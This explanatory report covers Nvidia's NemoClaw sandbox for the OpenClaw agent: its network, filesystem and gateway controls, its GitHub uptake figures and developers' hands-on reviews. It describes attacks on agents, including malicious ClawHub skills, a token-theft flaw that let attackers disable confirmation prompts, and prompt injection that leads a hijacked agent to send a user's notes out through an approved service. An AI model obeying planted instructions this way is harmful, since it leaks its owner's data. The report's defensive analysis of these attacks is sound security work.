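# How developers, companies and security researchers received Nvidia's NemoClaw

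## What NemoClaw is and what it was meant to fix

NemoClaw is a free, open-source package from the chip maker Nvidia that installs an AI agent inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that isolates a program from the rest of the computer and the network. Nvidia released it on 16 March 2026 for the agent OpenClaw, which had become very popular over the winter and had developed a poor security record. Nvidia describes NemoClaw as the full deployment package, including the models, the tools and the harness, which is the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a loop for acting. A component called OpenShell enforces which files, networks and credentials the agent can reach, so most security claims about NemoClaw are claims about OpenShell. NemoClaw itself provides the settings and combines the components.

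### OpenClaw and its problems before March 2026

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first published OpenClaw in November 2025, under the name Clawdbot. He renamed it twice in late January 2026, to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw, after the AI company Anthropic objected that the original name was too close to that of its model Claude. It began as a one-hour side project, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia turns OpenClaw into an enterprise platform with NemoClaw*. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, and the user usually directs it through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. A language model decides what to do next and OpenClaw does it, for example by editing a file, running a command or sending an email. This access made OpenClaw attractive, but it also means that an attacker who takes control of the agent can use whatever the agent can, which on an ordinary installation included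 the owner's files, saved passwords and logged-in accounts.

The most visible trouble came from skills, the add-ons that give OpenClaw new abilities. Users download many of them from a public marketplace, ClawHub, where almost anyone could publish during the first months. The three counts of bad skills in circulation measure different things. The security company Koi Security audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the start of February 2026 and judged 341 of them malicious, most of them from a single campaign that tricked users into installing password-stealing software. Antiy, a Chinese security company, later counted 1,184 malicious skills over the marketplace's history, including ones that ClawHub had already removed. Snyk, a software security company, scanned 3,984 skills and found at least one security flaw in 1,467 of them. Snyk described these in its headline as malicious payloads, but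 a flaw can be as ordinary as a carelessly stored password, and Snyk's reviewers confirmed malicious code in only 76 skills. The Koi and Antiy counts are therefore better measures of deliberate attacks than the 1,467 figure.

A flaw in OpenClaw itself was arguably worse. It was catalogued publicly as CVE-2026-25253 and rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. OpenClaw's browser-based control page took the address of the server it should connect to from the link that opened it, then sent the owner's access token to that address without asking. If the owner clicked a prepared link just once, an attacker could use the token to log in to the agent, switch off its confirmation prompts and run commands on the owner's computer. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw at the end of January. The attack was so effective because OpenClaw's safeguards were its own settings, which anyone who controlled the agent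 could turn off.

Some owners had also left their agents reachable from the open internet, sometimes without authentication, and scans early in the year found large numbers of these exposed agents. Even a patched OpenClaw that was not reachable from the internet and had no bad skills was still vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent treats text planted in a web page, file or message as instructions. No software update removes this weakness, because much of what the agent is used for requires reading untrusted text.

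### The launch at GTC

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced NemoClaw in his keynote at GTC, the company's developer conference in San Jose, California, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia announces NemoClaw for the OpenClaw community*. Quartz's *Nvidia wants in on the OpenClaw craze* (2026) reports that he called OpenClaw, the agent underneath NemoClaw, "the operating system for personal AI". Visitors to the conference could set up a live NemoClaw assistant from 16 to 19 March at what Nvidia called a build-a-claw event.

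In a blog post that week, Nvidia said that the use of agents like OpenClaw had increased concerns about security, privacy and the cost of tokens, the units of text that cloud services charge for. Nvidia offered OpenShell for security. For privacy and cost, it offered Nemotron, its family of open models, which users can run on their own machines with no charge per token. Running models locally also benefits Nvidia because it sells the hardware. VentureBeat (2026) listed the intended machines, from GeForce RTX gaming PCs to the DGX Spark and DGX Station, Nvidia's desktop computers for AI work, and repeated the promise that teams could run agents on them without sending sensitive data through the cloud.

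### What the install command does

The user pastes one line into a terminal to download and run a script from Nvidia's website. Four stages follow, which Nvidia (2026) describes in the README, the introductory page of the code repository.

The script first installs Node.js, which NemoClaw needs to run, if the computer doesn't already have it. It then installs NemoClaw. Both go in the user's own directories and don't require administrator rights. In the spring, users had to install Docker, the program that runs the sandbox as a container, before running the script. By October, the script could install Docker on Linux after asking for an administrator password.

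A setup wizard then creates the sandbox and installs a fresh copy of OpenClaw inside it. NemoClaw does not sandbox an agent that is already on the machine, so existing OpenClaw users start again with a new one, and any old installation they keep is no safer than before. The wizard works from a blueprint, a versioned set of settings, so two people who make the same choices should get much the same sandbox.

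The third stage connects a model. The user can pick Nvidia's hosted service, another company's (such as OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's) or a model on the local machine. In the README's example, the agent used Nemotron 3 Super, running on Nvidia's servers. According to Nvidia's *Release Notes* (2026), the default for new users of that service changed in October to a later model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Using Nvidia's servers by default is slightly at odds with the privacy argument from the launch. Nvidia was plainer about this default in an early README, which described NemoClaw as a stack with "inference routed through NVIDIA cloud". Inference means running the model to get an answer, and it happened on Nvidia's computers unless the user chose otherwise. Users can keep everything on their own machine, but they have to choose that option and the machine must be powerful enough to run a useful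 model.

Last, the wizard applies the network policy, which lists the outside addresses the agent may contact and the programs it may use to contact them. The user chooses how strict the policy is. The standard setting, Balanced, allows access to the main download sites for JavaScript and Python code, the model library Hugging Face and the package manager Homebrew. The Restricted setting leaves these out. Connecting a chat app or a web search service adds the addresses that service needs.

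"One command" fairly describes how the installation starts, but on most machines the user must then answer a series of questions. On Windows and on Nvidia's DGX computers, an express option fills in recommended answers. By late November the installer also tried by default to send Nvidia an anonymous record of each completed operation, though users can turn this reporting off.

### Five layers of control

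Nvidia's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* divides the protection into five layers. OpenShell enforces much of it through a gateway, a checkpoint outside the agent's control that the sandbox's traffic must pass through.

| Layer | What it controls | Can it change while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Where the agent can connect | Yes, by a policy command or an operator's approval |
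| Filesystem | What the agent can read and write | No, the access rules need a new sandbox |
| Process | What the agent can execute | No, a change needs a new sandbox |
| Gateway authentication | Which devices and clients can reach the gateway | No, setup fixes it |
| Inference | Which models the agent can use | Yes, by a NemoClaw command |

The split follows how people use agents. An owner will often want to add a website or try another model in the middle of a job, and starting over each time would be tiresome. Nobody should need to give the agent new powers over the operating system halfway through a task, and if an attacker has taken over the agent, a rule that no one can loosen on a live sandbox offers more protection.

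NemoClaw restricts file access with Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that limits which paths a program may open, and with the container's separation from the host's disk. The process layer stops the agent from gaining administrator powers, making certain dangerous requests to the kernel, or launching copies of itself until the machine freezes. Gateway authentication requires each browser or other device to be paired before it can control the agent.

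Besides choosing a model, the inference layer protects the API key that a cloud model requires, a secret string that identifies the paying customer. OpenShell keeps this key outside the sandbox, so a malicious skill that searches the sandbox will not find it. The agent sends its request with a placeholder or through a special internal address, and OpenShell adds the real key on the way out.

Network rules are the most detailed of the five. OpenShell blocks every connection unless an entry allows it, and an entry can name a program as well as an address. In the preset for GitHub, for example, only the program git may connect to the main site. OpenShell uses the kernel to identify the program making the connection, so a renamed script does not pass for git. It also takes a cryptographic fingerprint of each program on first use. If someone swaps the program while the sandbox runs, the fingerprint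 no longer matches and OpenShell blocks the request. An entry can also limit what the agent does at an address, for example by letting it read pages but not post anything.

That last control works only if OpenShell inspects the traffic. When inspection is on for an entry, OpenShell decrypts the traffic and checks each request. Otherwise, it checks only the address, port and program. Nvidia advises inspection wherever possible but makes exceptions, including one for npm, the main JavaScript download site, because a common client program doesn't work with it. A Personal setting also lets every program in the sandbox contact almost any address on the two standard web ports without inspection. Nvidia recommends it only for trusted work with trusted data. This setting removes most of the network layer's protection, although the other four layers still apply.

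NemoClaw addresses some of the troubles of early 2026 better than others. Bad skills can still get in, since the ordinary policy lets the agent both fetch from and post to ClawHub, but they can do less damage. A password stealer inside the sandbox finds no browser passwords, and it cannot send what it does find to a server the policy leaves out. NemoClaw addresses the token theft more directly. Someone who takes over the agent can still rewrite OpenClaw's settings, which Nvidia tells users not to treat as a security boundary, but the agent cannot edit the OpenShell policy, which is kept elsewhere. NemoClaw guards against accidental exposure with the pairing step, and Nvidia advises owners to reach a remote agent through an encrypted tunnel rather than an open port.

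Nvidia also lists weaknesses in its design. In the standard setup, the agent runs under the same user account as the processes that manage it inside the sandbox, so a hostile agent could interfere with or impersonate them. NemoClaw's health checks can therefore confirm that something is responding, but not what it is. Starting the agent outside NemoClaw bypasses the network rules entirely.

### A blocked request, step by step

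Suppose a user asks the agent for train times, and the agent runs the download program curl to fetch them from a timetable site. No entry in the policy covers that site.

The connection can leave the sandbox only through OpenShell's gateway, which checks whether the policy has an entry allowing curl to reach that destination and port. There is none, so the gateway blocks the connection and the agent receives an error, typically HTTP 403 ("Forbidden"). Nvidia has had to add guidance for OpenClaw on how to interpret the error, because a block by the gateway can look like a refusal by the website.

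On the host computer, the attempt appears as a pending item in OpenShell's terminal display. Nvidia's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests* says the display shows the destination and port, the program that made the request and, where available, the type of request and the exact page. The operator can press one key to approve the request, another to reject it, or a third to approve all pending requests after a confirmation. If nobody is watching the display, the site stays blocked, which is safe but inconvenient when the assistant is meant to work through the night.

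If the operator approves, OpenShell adds the timetable site to the running sandbox's policy, and later attempts go through. According to the early June instructions in Nvidia's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests* (2026), an approval ended when the sandbox stopped. It now survives restarts and ends only when the owner destroys the sandbox and creates a new one. This spares people from approving the same site repeatedly, but a hasty approval can now stay in effect for weeks. Nvidia warns about sites that host files for anyone, because approving one for a single download lets the agent fetch anything else on it too.

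OpenShell always blocks a few destinations, including the internal address where cloud providers hand out login credentials to the machines they rent out. Attackers often target this address, and Nvidia tells operators not to try to allow it.

The gateway can check where a request is going and sometimes what type it is, but not why the agent is making it. If a sentence planted on the timetable site gets the agent to send the user's notes to a stranger on Telegram, and the user has connected Telegram, no prompt appears because Telegram is already on the list of allowed addresses. Nvidia acknowledges this when it calls each allowed address a potential path for data to leave. How well the policy limits those paths depends on how short the owner keeps the list.

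### Requirements and the alpha label

NemoClaw can run on an ordinary laptop when used with a hosted model. Nvidia's *Prerequisites* lists a minimum of four virtual processor cores, 8 GB of memory and 20 GB of free disk space, and recommends 16 GB of memory and 40 GB of disk space. With less than 8 GB of memory, the installation may run out because it has to unpack a sandbox image that is about 2.4 GB compressed. The list does not include an Nvidia graphics card, and users need a capable one only for some local models.

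Platform support is narrower than the launch coverage suggested. Nvidia tests mainly on the DGX Spark and on Linux, where Ubuntu 24.04 is the version it has validated on real machines. Other versions of Linux may work, but Nvidia has not validated them. It labels Macs with Apple's own processors, Windows (through its built-in Linux layer, WSL2) and the DGX Station "Tested with limitations". The sandbox runs on Docker by default, but since the spring Nvidia has added support for Podman, which does not need administrator rights, on some Linux and Windows machines. The difference has some bearing on security because, on Linux, an account with permission to use Docker effectively has full control of the computer. Nvidia advises owners to give that permission only to people they trust.

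Nvidia released all of this as alpha software, an early version that it considered unfinished. In the README at launch, Nvidia told developers to "expect rough edges", and in the early documentation Nvidia (2026) wrote, "Do not use this software in production environments." At the end of May, the README still had a prominent notice that NemoClaw was not ready for production.

By late 2026 Nvidia displayed the alpha warning less prominently than in March, but it still classed NemoClaw as alpha software. The release notes in late October called it an early preview, at version 0.0.138. On 22 November the documentation's front page opened with no alpha notice. A week later the notice was also gone from near the top of the README, Nvidia's *NemoClaw*, but a passage on support further down still called NemoClaw "an alpha project" and promised no specific response time for bug reports. Elsewhere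 Nvidia had begun to write as if people were using NemoClaw for serious work, and its October security guidance included advice for "production workflows". A company deciding in December 2026 whether to rely on NemoClaw should still treat it as alpha software.

NemoClaw is also changing. Nvidia announces at the top of the same README that all future development will go into Agent Configs, a new way of running NemoClaw that it presents as simpler to set up and more flexible. The original setup remains available, with a guide for users who want to switch. NemoClaw was first built for OpenClaw, which is still the default agent, but it now also supports Hermes and LangChain Deep Agents Code.

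## Public counts of interest and uptake

Nvidia develops NemoClaw in public on GitHub, a website for hosting code, and most of the available figures on its popularity come from there. The most prominent is the star count, the number of GitHub users who have bookmarked the project, which GitHub displays on the project's page. Users can star a project without installing it. Some people star a project because they use it, others because they mean to look at it later or like the idea.

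### Stars and the pace of growth

Nvidia's NemoClaw repository had about 22,900 stars on 3 November 2026, the latest count available, according to Star History, a website that tracks GitHub figures. Most of the stars came in the first 67 days. Nvidia opened the repository on 15 March, the day before the launch, and jc-aiwiki (2026), an online collection of notes on AI tools, recorded 20,575 stars on 21 May, an average of about 307 a day. The software directory OpenAlternative listed 22,679 on 8 October, a gain of 2,104 in 140 days, or about 15 a day.

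Even the figure of 307 stars a day understates how quickly the early stars came. *NemoClaw by NVIDIA*, an entry in SourcePulse, another directory of open-source projects, listed 20,195 stars on 9 May, 1,559 of them from the previous 30 days. That implies NemoClaw had about 18,600 stars by 9 April, so four-fifths of its November total arrived in its first 25 days.

| Date in 2026 | Stars | Average gain per day since the row above |
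|---|---|---|
| 15 March | 0 | |
| 9 April | about 18,600 (by subtraction) | about 745 |
| 9 May | 20,195 | 52 |
| 21 May | 20,575 | 32 |
| 8 October | 22,679 | 15 |
| 3 November | about 22,900 | about 8 |

NemoClaw drew more interest on GitHub in the summer than in the early autumn. The project, written mainly in TypeScript, reached GitHub's daily list of trending TypeScript projects twice in June, in ninth place on the 4th and twelfth on the 24th. OpenAlternative counted 143 new stars in the 30 days to 8 October, about 5 a day, which implies about 18 a day between late May and early September.

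Star History's own weekly figure for early November is higher, at 86 new stars, or 12 a day. But its weekly figures may be incomplete. It recorded only one upload of code to the repository that week, which seems too few given that Nvidia released seven new versions between late October and the start of December. The change in the total since 8 October is probably a better guide, although it is calculated from a rounded number.

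NemoClaw drew much less attention on Product Hunt, a site where members vote on new products. According to hunted.space, which tracks launches there, NemoClaw appeared on 19 March, received 125 upvotes and 3 comments, and finished 13th that day. Chris Messina, a Product Hunt member, submitted it, whereas makers submit about 79% of the site's featured launches. Nvidia's lack of a campaign may partly explain the modest result. One commenter asked whether NemoClaw can distinguish actions that are risky but intended from those that are simply wrong. Another asked what happens when an agent's decision conflicts with its safety limits. Neither described having used it. Because the votes came from visitors to one site on a single day, they are weaker evidence of interest than the stars, and no better as evidence of use.

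### Why new stars fall after a launch

NemoClaw's daily gain in stars fell from about 745 to fewer than 10, mostly because each user can star a project only once and the people most likely to be interested tend to hear about it at launch. In this case, they heard through a keynote by Nvidia's chief executive and the press coverage that followed. If a thousand people installed and starred NemoClaw in March and were still running it every day in October, they would have added nothing to October's new stars. The daily gain therefore measures how fast newly interested people are arriving, and it can fall to almost nothing while the number of users holds steady or grows.

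NanoClaw, a lightweight alternative to OpenClaw that runs in containers for security, started in January 2026 and went through a similar decline. Star History's *qwibitai/nanoclaw* (2026) records 889 new stars a week on 14 March, and Star History's *nanocoai/nanoclaw* (2026), a later record of the project, shows 69 a week on 1 November, a fall of 92%. By then NanoClaw and NemoClaw were gaining stars at about the same slow rate, although NanoClaw is a small independent project and NemoClaw has Nvidia's backing.

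OpenClaw also slowed, gaining only 259 stars in the week to 19 May, according to Star History's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026), after averaging about 1,900 a day since mid-February. Its developers uploaded code about 1,600 times that week, so they were plainly still working on it.

NemoClaw's use may still have fallen. Many people may have tried it in March, found it awkward and gone back to what they had before. Most would have left their stars in place because they had little reason to remove them, so a rising total is not evidence that use is rising.

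NemoClaw passed 20,000 stars in about two months, which suggests that the launch caught the attention of a large number of developers. jc-aiwiki went further, calling the milestone "the loudest signal yet" that OpenClaw had matured from a community project into infrastructure. But most of those stars arrived within four weeks of the launch, when hardly anyone could have relied on NemoClaw for long, and in the same notes jc-aiwiki advised readers not to move production work to it yet.

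### Comparison with OpenClaw and OpenShell

NemoClaw had 20,575 GitHub stars on 21 May, which would be a large number for most software projects. OpenClaw had about 18 times as many, with about 372,800 on 19 May. Star History ranked OpenClaw sixth among all projects on GitHub, and in November it ranked NemoClaw 1,940th.

That comparison favours OpenClaw, which had a head start of almost four months. According to Nvidia's blog series *Nemotron Labs*, OpenClaw had passed 100,000 stars in January and 250,000 by March, so it was already famous when NemoClaw appeared. The gap is smaller when the two are compared at a similar age, but OpenClaw still leads. On 15 February, 82 days after OpenClaw's first commit, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that it had 196,000 stars. NemoClaw had roughly 21,000 at the same age, about a ninth as many.

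The 1-to-18 ratio between the May totals does not measure the share of OpenClaw users who had adopted NemoClaw. The totals count overlapping groups whose make-up is unknown. Many people starred OpenClaw when it was famous over the winter but never ran it, and someone can run OpenClaw inside NemoClaw without having starred either. A package that adds restrictions to another program also naturally has a smaller audience than the program itself.

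OpenShell, a component of NemoClaw, shows how far stars can diverge from installations. It had 8,300 stars on 22 August, according to Star History's *NVIDIA/OpenShell* (2026), well under half of NemoClaw's total. But it must be on at least as many machines as NemoClaw, because every working copy of NemoClaw contains it and people can also run it on its own. Most NemoClaw users probably never visit OpenShell's page, because the installer fetches OpenShell for them.

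### Commits, issues and forks

Nvidia's repository had 593 commits (recorded changes to the code) on 8 April, or about 25 for each day since it opened. This figure measures the maintainers' work. A company can pay engineers to produce thousands of commits for software that nobody runs, and popular software that is finished may need very few. Teams also differ in how they commit, with some recording every small step and others combining a week's changes into one commit. It is therefore hard to conclude much from the contrast with OpenClaw, which had 10,000 commits by mid-February.

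Other figures show that work on the code continued after the launch publicity faded. SourcePulse counted 1,130 pull requests (proposed code changes) and 619 issues (bug reports and requests) in the 30 days to 9 May. Together they averaged about 58 a day, slightly more than the number of new stars over the same period.

Activity on the code seems to have been roughly as intense in the autumn as in the spring, while new stars had fallen to a small fraction of their early rate. Nvidia's release notes for version 0.0.140, from the autumn, refer to pull request 13,879. GitHub numbers a project's issues, pull requests and any discussion threads in one sequence, so the project had averaged about 60 of these a day over the roughly seven and a half months since March.

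Issues are better evidence of use than stars, because people usually have to try a program before they can report that it broke. The 619 issues are good evidence that people were installing and testing NemoClaw in the spring, but they don't show how many. One tester can file dozens, Nvidia's own staff can file them too, and most satisfied users never file any. A count of the distinct people outside Nvidia who had opened an issue would be more useful, but SourcePulse does not publish one. In November, Star History counted 186 contributors, or people whose changes had gone into the code. That total doesn't separate Nvidia's employees from volunteers, and contributors are a small and unusual group among any program's users.

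The number of forks is only a rough measure of uptake. A fork is a personal copy of a GitHub repository, which a developer typically makes in order to change the code. NemoClaw had about 3,200 forks in early November, compared with 12,700 for NanoClaw at about the same time and 77,300 for OpenClaw in May. Some developers do serious work in their forks to adapt the software, but others never change the copy. NemoClaw's installer downloads the code directly, so ordinary users don't need to make a fork, and there could be far more installations than forks.

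People can also buy stars and forks or generate them with fake accounts. In LFX Insights' *MinIO*, a page of statistics on an unrelated storage project, the Linux Foundation warns that both counts can be artificially inflated and advises readers to consider forks alongside other measures. This general warning is not evidence that NemoClaw's counts are inflated, but it is another reason not to rely on small differences between projects.

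### The missing number of installations

Nvidia does not appear to have released total figures for NemoClaw's installations, downloads or active users, and the usual substitute measures do not make up for the missing figures.

NemoClaw's installations would not appear in the download counts that npm publishes for many JavaScript and TypeScript programs, because its installer gets the main program from GitHub. An early installation log posted by the user asokolsky contains the line "Installing NemoClaw from GitHub", after which the installer fetches several hundred supporting packages. Download counts for those packages can't be used to measure NemoClaw's installations, because many other programs use them too. GitHub records how often people copy a repository, but it shows those figures only to the project's maintainers.

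Container pulls, the downloads of the ready-made image from which NemoClaw builds a sandbox, would come closer to measuring uptake, but even a published total would need careful interpretation. Nvidia releases new versions so often that one user who rebuilds the sandbox after each update could account for dozens of pulls. Automated tests can pull the image many times a day. Conversely, a company might pull the image once, keep it on an internal server and install from there on a hundred machines.

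Nvidia began collecting more direct evidence of uptake only late in the year, through NemoClaw's anonymous operation reports. According to the release notes, the installer and supported commands began attempting to send these reports by default in version 0.0.136, but to a test server. Nvidia switched to its production server with version 0.0.141. The switch probably came in November. Nvidia's *NemoClaw CLI Commands Reference* still named the test server on 29 October, and its *Troubleshooting* named the production server by 1 December. Nvidia can therefore learn little from these reports about the spring and summer, when interest was highest.

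Nvidia's anonymous usage reports count operations rather than running agents. A user who sets up an assistant and leaves it alone for a month may generate one or two records, while a developer who keeps rebuilding a sandbox generates many. The reports leave out users who turn reporting off and machines that cannot reach Nvidia's server. They include automated test runs, which Nvidia labels so that it can separate them out. Because the reports are anonymous, it may be hard even for Nvidia to tell whether twenty commands came from one computer or twenty.

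The number of NemoClaw installations running at the end of 2026 is unknown. The star count sets neither a minimum nor a maximum, because most people who starred the project may never have installed it, and people can install it with the one-line command without a GitHub account. The public figures are compatible with anything from a few thousand active installations to several tens of thousands.

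## Developers' discussions and hands-on reviews

Far fewer developers wrote about NemoClaw than starred it, but those who did explained what they liked and disliked. Their first large public discussion was on Hacker News, a link-sharing forum popular with programmers, where the user hmokiguess posted NemoClaw's repository on 18 March 2026, two days after the launch. Within four hours the thread had 152 points and 113 comments. Most commenters were sceptical, often as much about OpenClaw itself as about Nvidia's package.

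### The objection on Hacker News

The leading commenter compared sandboxing OpenClaw to shutting a dog in a crate to protect important documents, then putting the documents in the crate with it. The commenter argued that an agent is useful because it can reach its owner's email, calendar and other services, which are also what it can damage. An agent allowed to tidy a mailbox can empty it even from inside a sandbox. Another commenter agreed that the real danger was access to accounts such as Slack and email, not to the local disk.

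Several people replied that owners do not have to give an agent access to everything. One said that an agent that keeps an online service running around the clock needs some data, permission to propose changes to one code repository and perhaps permission to restart the service, but no access to anyone's email. Another described giving the agent its own Google account, forwarding messages to it and sharing a calendar with it. The agent can then read the owner's forwarded mail but send only under its own name, and it can add appointments but not delete the owner's. Even this commenter doubted that the benefit was worth the effort and suspected that a secure agent would be barely useful.

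These replies are sensible, but they give little reason to choose NemoClaw, because an owner can also set up a separate Google account for plain OpenClaw. In both cases, Google's permissions provide the protection. Nvidia's sandbox protects what the owner never meant to share, such as passwords and private files elsewhere on the computer. Exposure of that data may be most of the risk with a coding agent on a developer's main machine, but it is probably a small part of the risk with an email assistant.

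Another commenter came closer to answering the objection by noting that the agent's traffic passes through OpenShell's gateway, so the owner can write policies that block outgoing requests. Read-only rules, for example, do more than the crate in the analogy. But an assistant whose job is to answer email must be able to send it, and a rule that allows this can't keep out bad replies. Security analysts later emphasized this problem of permitted actions more.

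One commenter who admired OpenShell criticised how it handled credentials. According to Nvidia's description at the time, credentials entered the sandbox as environment variables, which programs running there can read. The commenter recommended giving the agent substitute credentials instead. Nvidia's later documentation describes this kind of arrangement for model keys.

Other commenters distrusted Nvidia's motives. They noticed that OpenShell sent model requests to Nvidia's cloud, and guessed that the company wanted the revenue or the data. Commenters also argued over the public code history, which began only on the Saturday before the announcement. Some took this as a sign of a rushed project, while others pointed out that a company can develop code privately and tidy the history before publishing it.

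The thread also contains some indirect support for NemoClaw. Several people had tried to run OpenClaw in Docker themselves and given up, one after hours of failed attempts. A ready-made sandbox would have been useful to them even if the idea was not new. But the discussion took place two days after the launch, and hardly anyone in it described running NemoClaw, so the comments are better evidence of what developers expected than of how the software performed.

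### Hands-on tests in the spring

Adam Conway, lead technical editor of the technology site XDA, ran NemoClaw for several days on a Lenovo ThinkStation PGX, a small workstation with the same Nvidia GB10 chip as the DGX Spark. Claw Times reported in early April that Conway thought the containment was well designed and wrote that running OpenClaw inside NemoClaw "is much better than running it bare". But he called the resulting assistant "almost useless out of the box". His initial network policy allowed only the main download sites for Python and JavaScript code, so it blocked even a request for the weather. After running overnight, the browser dashboard stopped responding, although the agent still answered on Telegram.

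Conway's larger criticism, like the one on Hacker News, was that a planted instruction can still make the agent misuse a service the owner has approved. He concluded that NemoClaw limits the harm from a hijacked agent but does not make it safe for OpenClaw to read untrusted text.

Reviewers who mainly wanted to get the software running were more favourable. Morishige, an engineer at the Japanese company Classmethod, installed it on a DGX Spark within days of GTC. In *I tried running NVIDIA NemoClaw on DGX Spark* (2026), Morishige confirmed that an agent could run entirely on the local machine and that the sandbox blocked a connection to a site the policy did not allow. Morishige praised the decision to enforce the rules outside the agent, but listed faults that the documentation had not warned of. One was that the dashboard connection occasionally dropped some time after setup, which may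 be related to what Conway saw.

In ai-field-notes' *The Sandbox Tax That Wasn't*, Manav Sehgal measured in April how much the sandbox slows responses, also on a DGX Spark. With the model already loaded, a short programming question took 26 seconds to answer directly and 52 seconds through NemoClaw. Sehgal called this a sandbox tax of about two times and considered it low enough to make NemoClaw the default for exploratory work.

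The sandbox probably accounts for only part of the extra 26 seconds. The faster figure came from the model without an agent, so the difference includes work that OpenClaw would also do outside a sandbox. Sehgal could not separate the two because the unsandboxed OpenClaw kept asking for a name and time zone instead of answering. In a later measurement, the proxy that carries model requests out of the sandbox added only 20 to 30 milliseconds. These results come from very few prompts, but they suggest that OpenClaw causes most of the delay. Morishige's figures also support this, as Nvidia's smaller Nemotron model answered in 0.6 seconds when asked directly and in 15 seconds through the agent.

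Ajeet Singh Raina, a Docker specialist, ran plain OpenClaw and NemoClaw for about a week on more ordinary equipment, a MacBook Pro with 32 GB of memory and an Ubuntu virtual machine with 16 GB. *NemoClaw vs OpenClaw* recommends plain OpenClaw for lone developers experimenting on hardware they trust, and NemoClaw for shared machines or sensitive data. In the most telling test, Raina asked each agent to find login keys for Amazon's cloud service. Plain OpenClaw found two sets and printed parts of them, while NemoClaw's sandboxed agent could not open the file. Some details may be unreliable, because Raina's transcript shows a four-option approval prompt that doesn't match the one in Nvidia's documentation.

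Better Stack, which sells monitoring software, reviewed NemoClaw in a hands-on video. According to AInauten's *NemoClaw Review*, Better Stack found the security architecture solid but the setup rough and error-prone for newcomers. AInauten itself was concerned that frustrated teams might cut corners to get the software working.

### Camerono's bug reports

*Breaking the Claw!* (Cam, 2026) gives the most detailed account of dealing with the maintainers. It describes about 36 hours of work on a DGX Spark by a developer known on GitHub as camerono, whose eventual aim was to host dozens of automated tasks written by non-technical relatives. Cam filed six bugs on a Wednesday night at the end of April. By the following afternoon, Nvidia had shipped a fix for one that selected the wrong model provider when a user resumed an interrupted setup. A maintainer had explained the cause of another, and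 Cam had been thanked for reporting a third.

This was faster than Cam expected, but only the shipped fix was in NemoClaw. The other two replies concerned OpenClaw, which has its own maintainers. Nvidia's response was also uneven. Cam's first installation had failed because NemoClaw tried to apply changes written for one version of OpenClaw to a newer one. The person assigned to the report of this failure could not reproduce it and removed himself from the report, which was still unresolved on 1 May.

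A more serious fault kept Cam from using the sandbox at all, even on Nvidia's recommended hardware. Files in the agent's workspace belonged to the system's administrator account, while OpenClaw's gateway ran under an ordinary account and could not write to them. Cam therefore used plain OpenClaw, without the sandbox, to run a working agent that checked Wikipedia every five minutes, and planned to move it to NemoClaw once Nvidia fixed the permissions. Cam still called the sandboxing model sound and NemoClaw "right on the cusp".

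### How far the reviews can be trusted

One careful report is enough to show that a fault exists, especially when the tester gives the version and the error message, but not how many users encounter it. Reviewers are self-selected and tend to be more skilled and patient than most users. People who installed NemoClaw without trouble had little reason to write about it, and those who gave up after ten minutes may have had little to say.

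Conway, Morishige, Sehgal and Cam also used unusual hardware, machines with the GB10 chip, and mostly ran models locally. Their difficulties with local models are weak evidence of how NemoClaw performs on a laptop connected to a hosted model, which is the easier case. The security checks were brief. Morishige tried one forbidden website and Raina one forbidden file, which shows that those controls worked as intended but not that they would stop a determined attacker.

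All the dated tests come from March to the start of May, and NemoClaw has changed a lot since. Cam used version 0.0.29, and by late October Nvidia had reached 0.0.138. Independent hands-on reviews from the second half of 2026 are hard to find. *Setting up OpenClaw isn’t as straightforward* (Ahmed, 2026), published by Tom's Hardware in July, is about running OpenClaw itself, rather than NemoClaw, with local models on modest hardware. The evidence that Nvidia fixed the early faults therefore comes mostly from its own documentation, which is good evidence of what the company changed but weaker evidence that the changes worked for users.

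### Setup complaints and later fixes

Some installation failures depended on the machine. The DGX Spark has an ARM processor, unlike most PCs, and a user in the Nvidia forum thread *Total nightmare* had to patch an early version before it would build there. Morishige's build on the same kind of machine succeeded on 21 March, so the problem may have affected only some early copies. Morishige and Sehgal both had to deal with another program using the network port that NemoClaw needed for its dashboard. To avoid clashes between sandboxes, Nvidia has since made the setup wizard search eleven ports for a free one. According to Nvidia's later troubleshooting advice, users whose sandbox repeatedly crashed while looking up network addresses can now rerun the installer, which includes a fix.

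Other people also had trouble with the file permissions that stopped Cam. Conway ran into a closely related fault and had to change a directory's ownership by hand. mahu888's bug report, *Named agent workspace dirs created as root:root via openshell sandbox cp*, traced another case to copying existing agents into the sandbox. Some settings were read-only on purpose. *Total nightmare* reported that OpenClaw attached more than 26,000 characters of standing instructions to every request, and that a simple greeting took 23 to 60 seconds. Shortening the instructions was the obvious fix, but the sandbox didn't allow changes to that setting.

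Nvidia has since made the agent's settings directory writable by default, according to its *Understand Filesystem Controls*. This should remove both kinds of complaint, but an attacker who takes over the agent can now change those settings too. The earlier design was arguably safer, though several of its first users could not work with it. For sensitive work, Nvidia recommends locking the directory after setup.

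Nvidia has done less about memory use. Raina found that installation failed on machines with less than 8 GB of memory, and got around this by adding 8 GB of swap, which is disk space used as memory. Nvidia gives the same advice in later documentation and warns that it slows the process. Local models need far more memory, with the larger Nemotron model taking up about 88 GB on Morishige's machine and the smaller one about 27 GB.

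Support was limited beyond Linux on ordinary hardware. Raina called the macOS installation rough, and none of these testers reported trying Windows. Nvidia now lists both as tested with limitations. Some of Nvidia's own hardware also needed extra work. In JetsonHacks' *NemoClaw on Jetson Orin* (2026), a blogger had to change the system's network settings and rebuild part of OpenShell with an older firewall component to run the software on one of Nvidia's small computers for robots and other devices. The blogger then published scripts that make these changes for other owners.

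In March, developers were frustrated that the setup wizard offered so few model providers. Morishige could choose only Nvidia's cloud or Ollama, a program that runs models locally. *Migrating a Fully Customized OpenClaw Deployment into NVIDIA NemoClaw* describes skipping the wizard because it assumed a fresh installation and Nvidia's cloud. In the forum thread *NemoClaw on Spark* (2026), users noticed that instructions for vLLM, which also runs models locally, had disappeared from the documentation even though the blueprint still mentioned it. Nvidia has largely fixed these problems. The wizard now offers other companies' models, and one of Nvidia's later guides uses local vLLM throughout. Nvidia's autumn release notes also list a fix that preserves a user's custom model address during setup.

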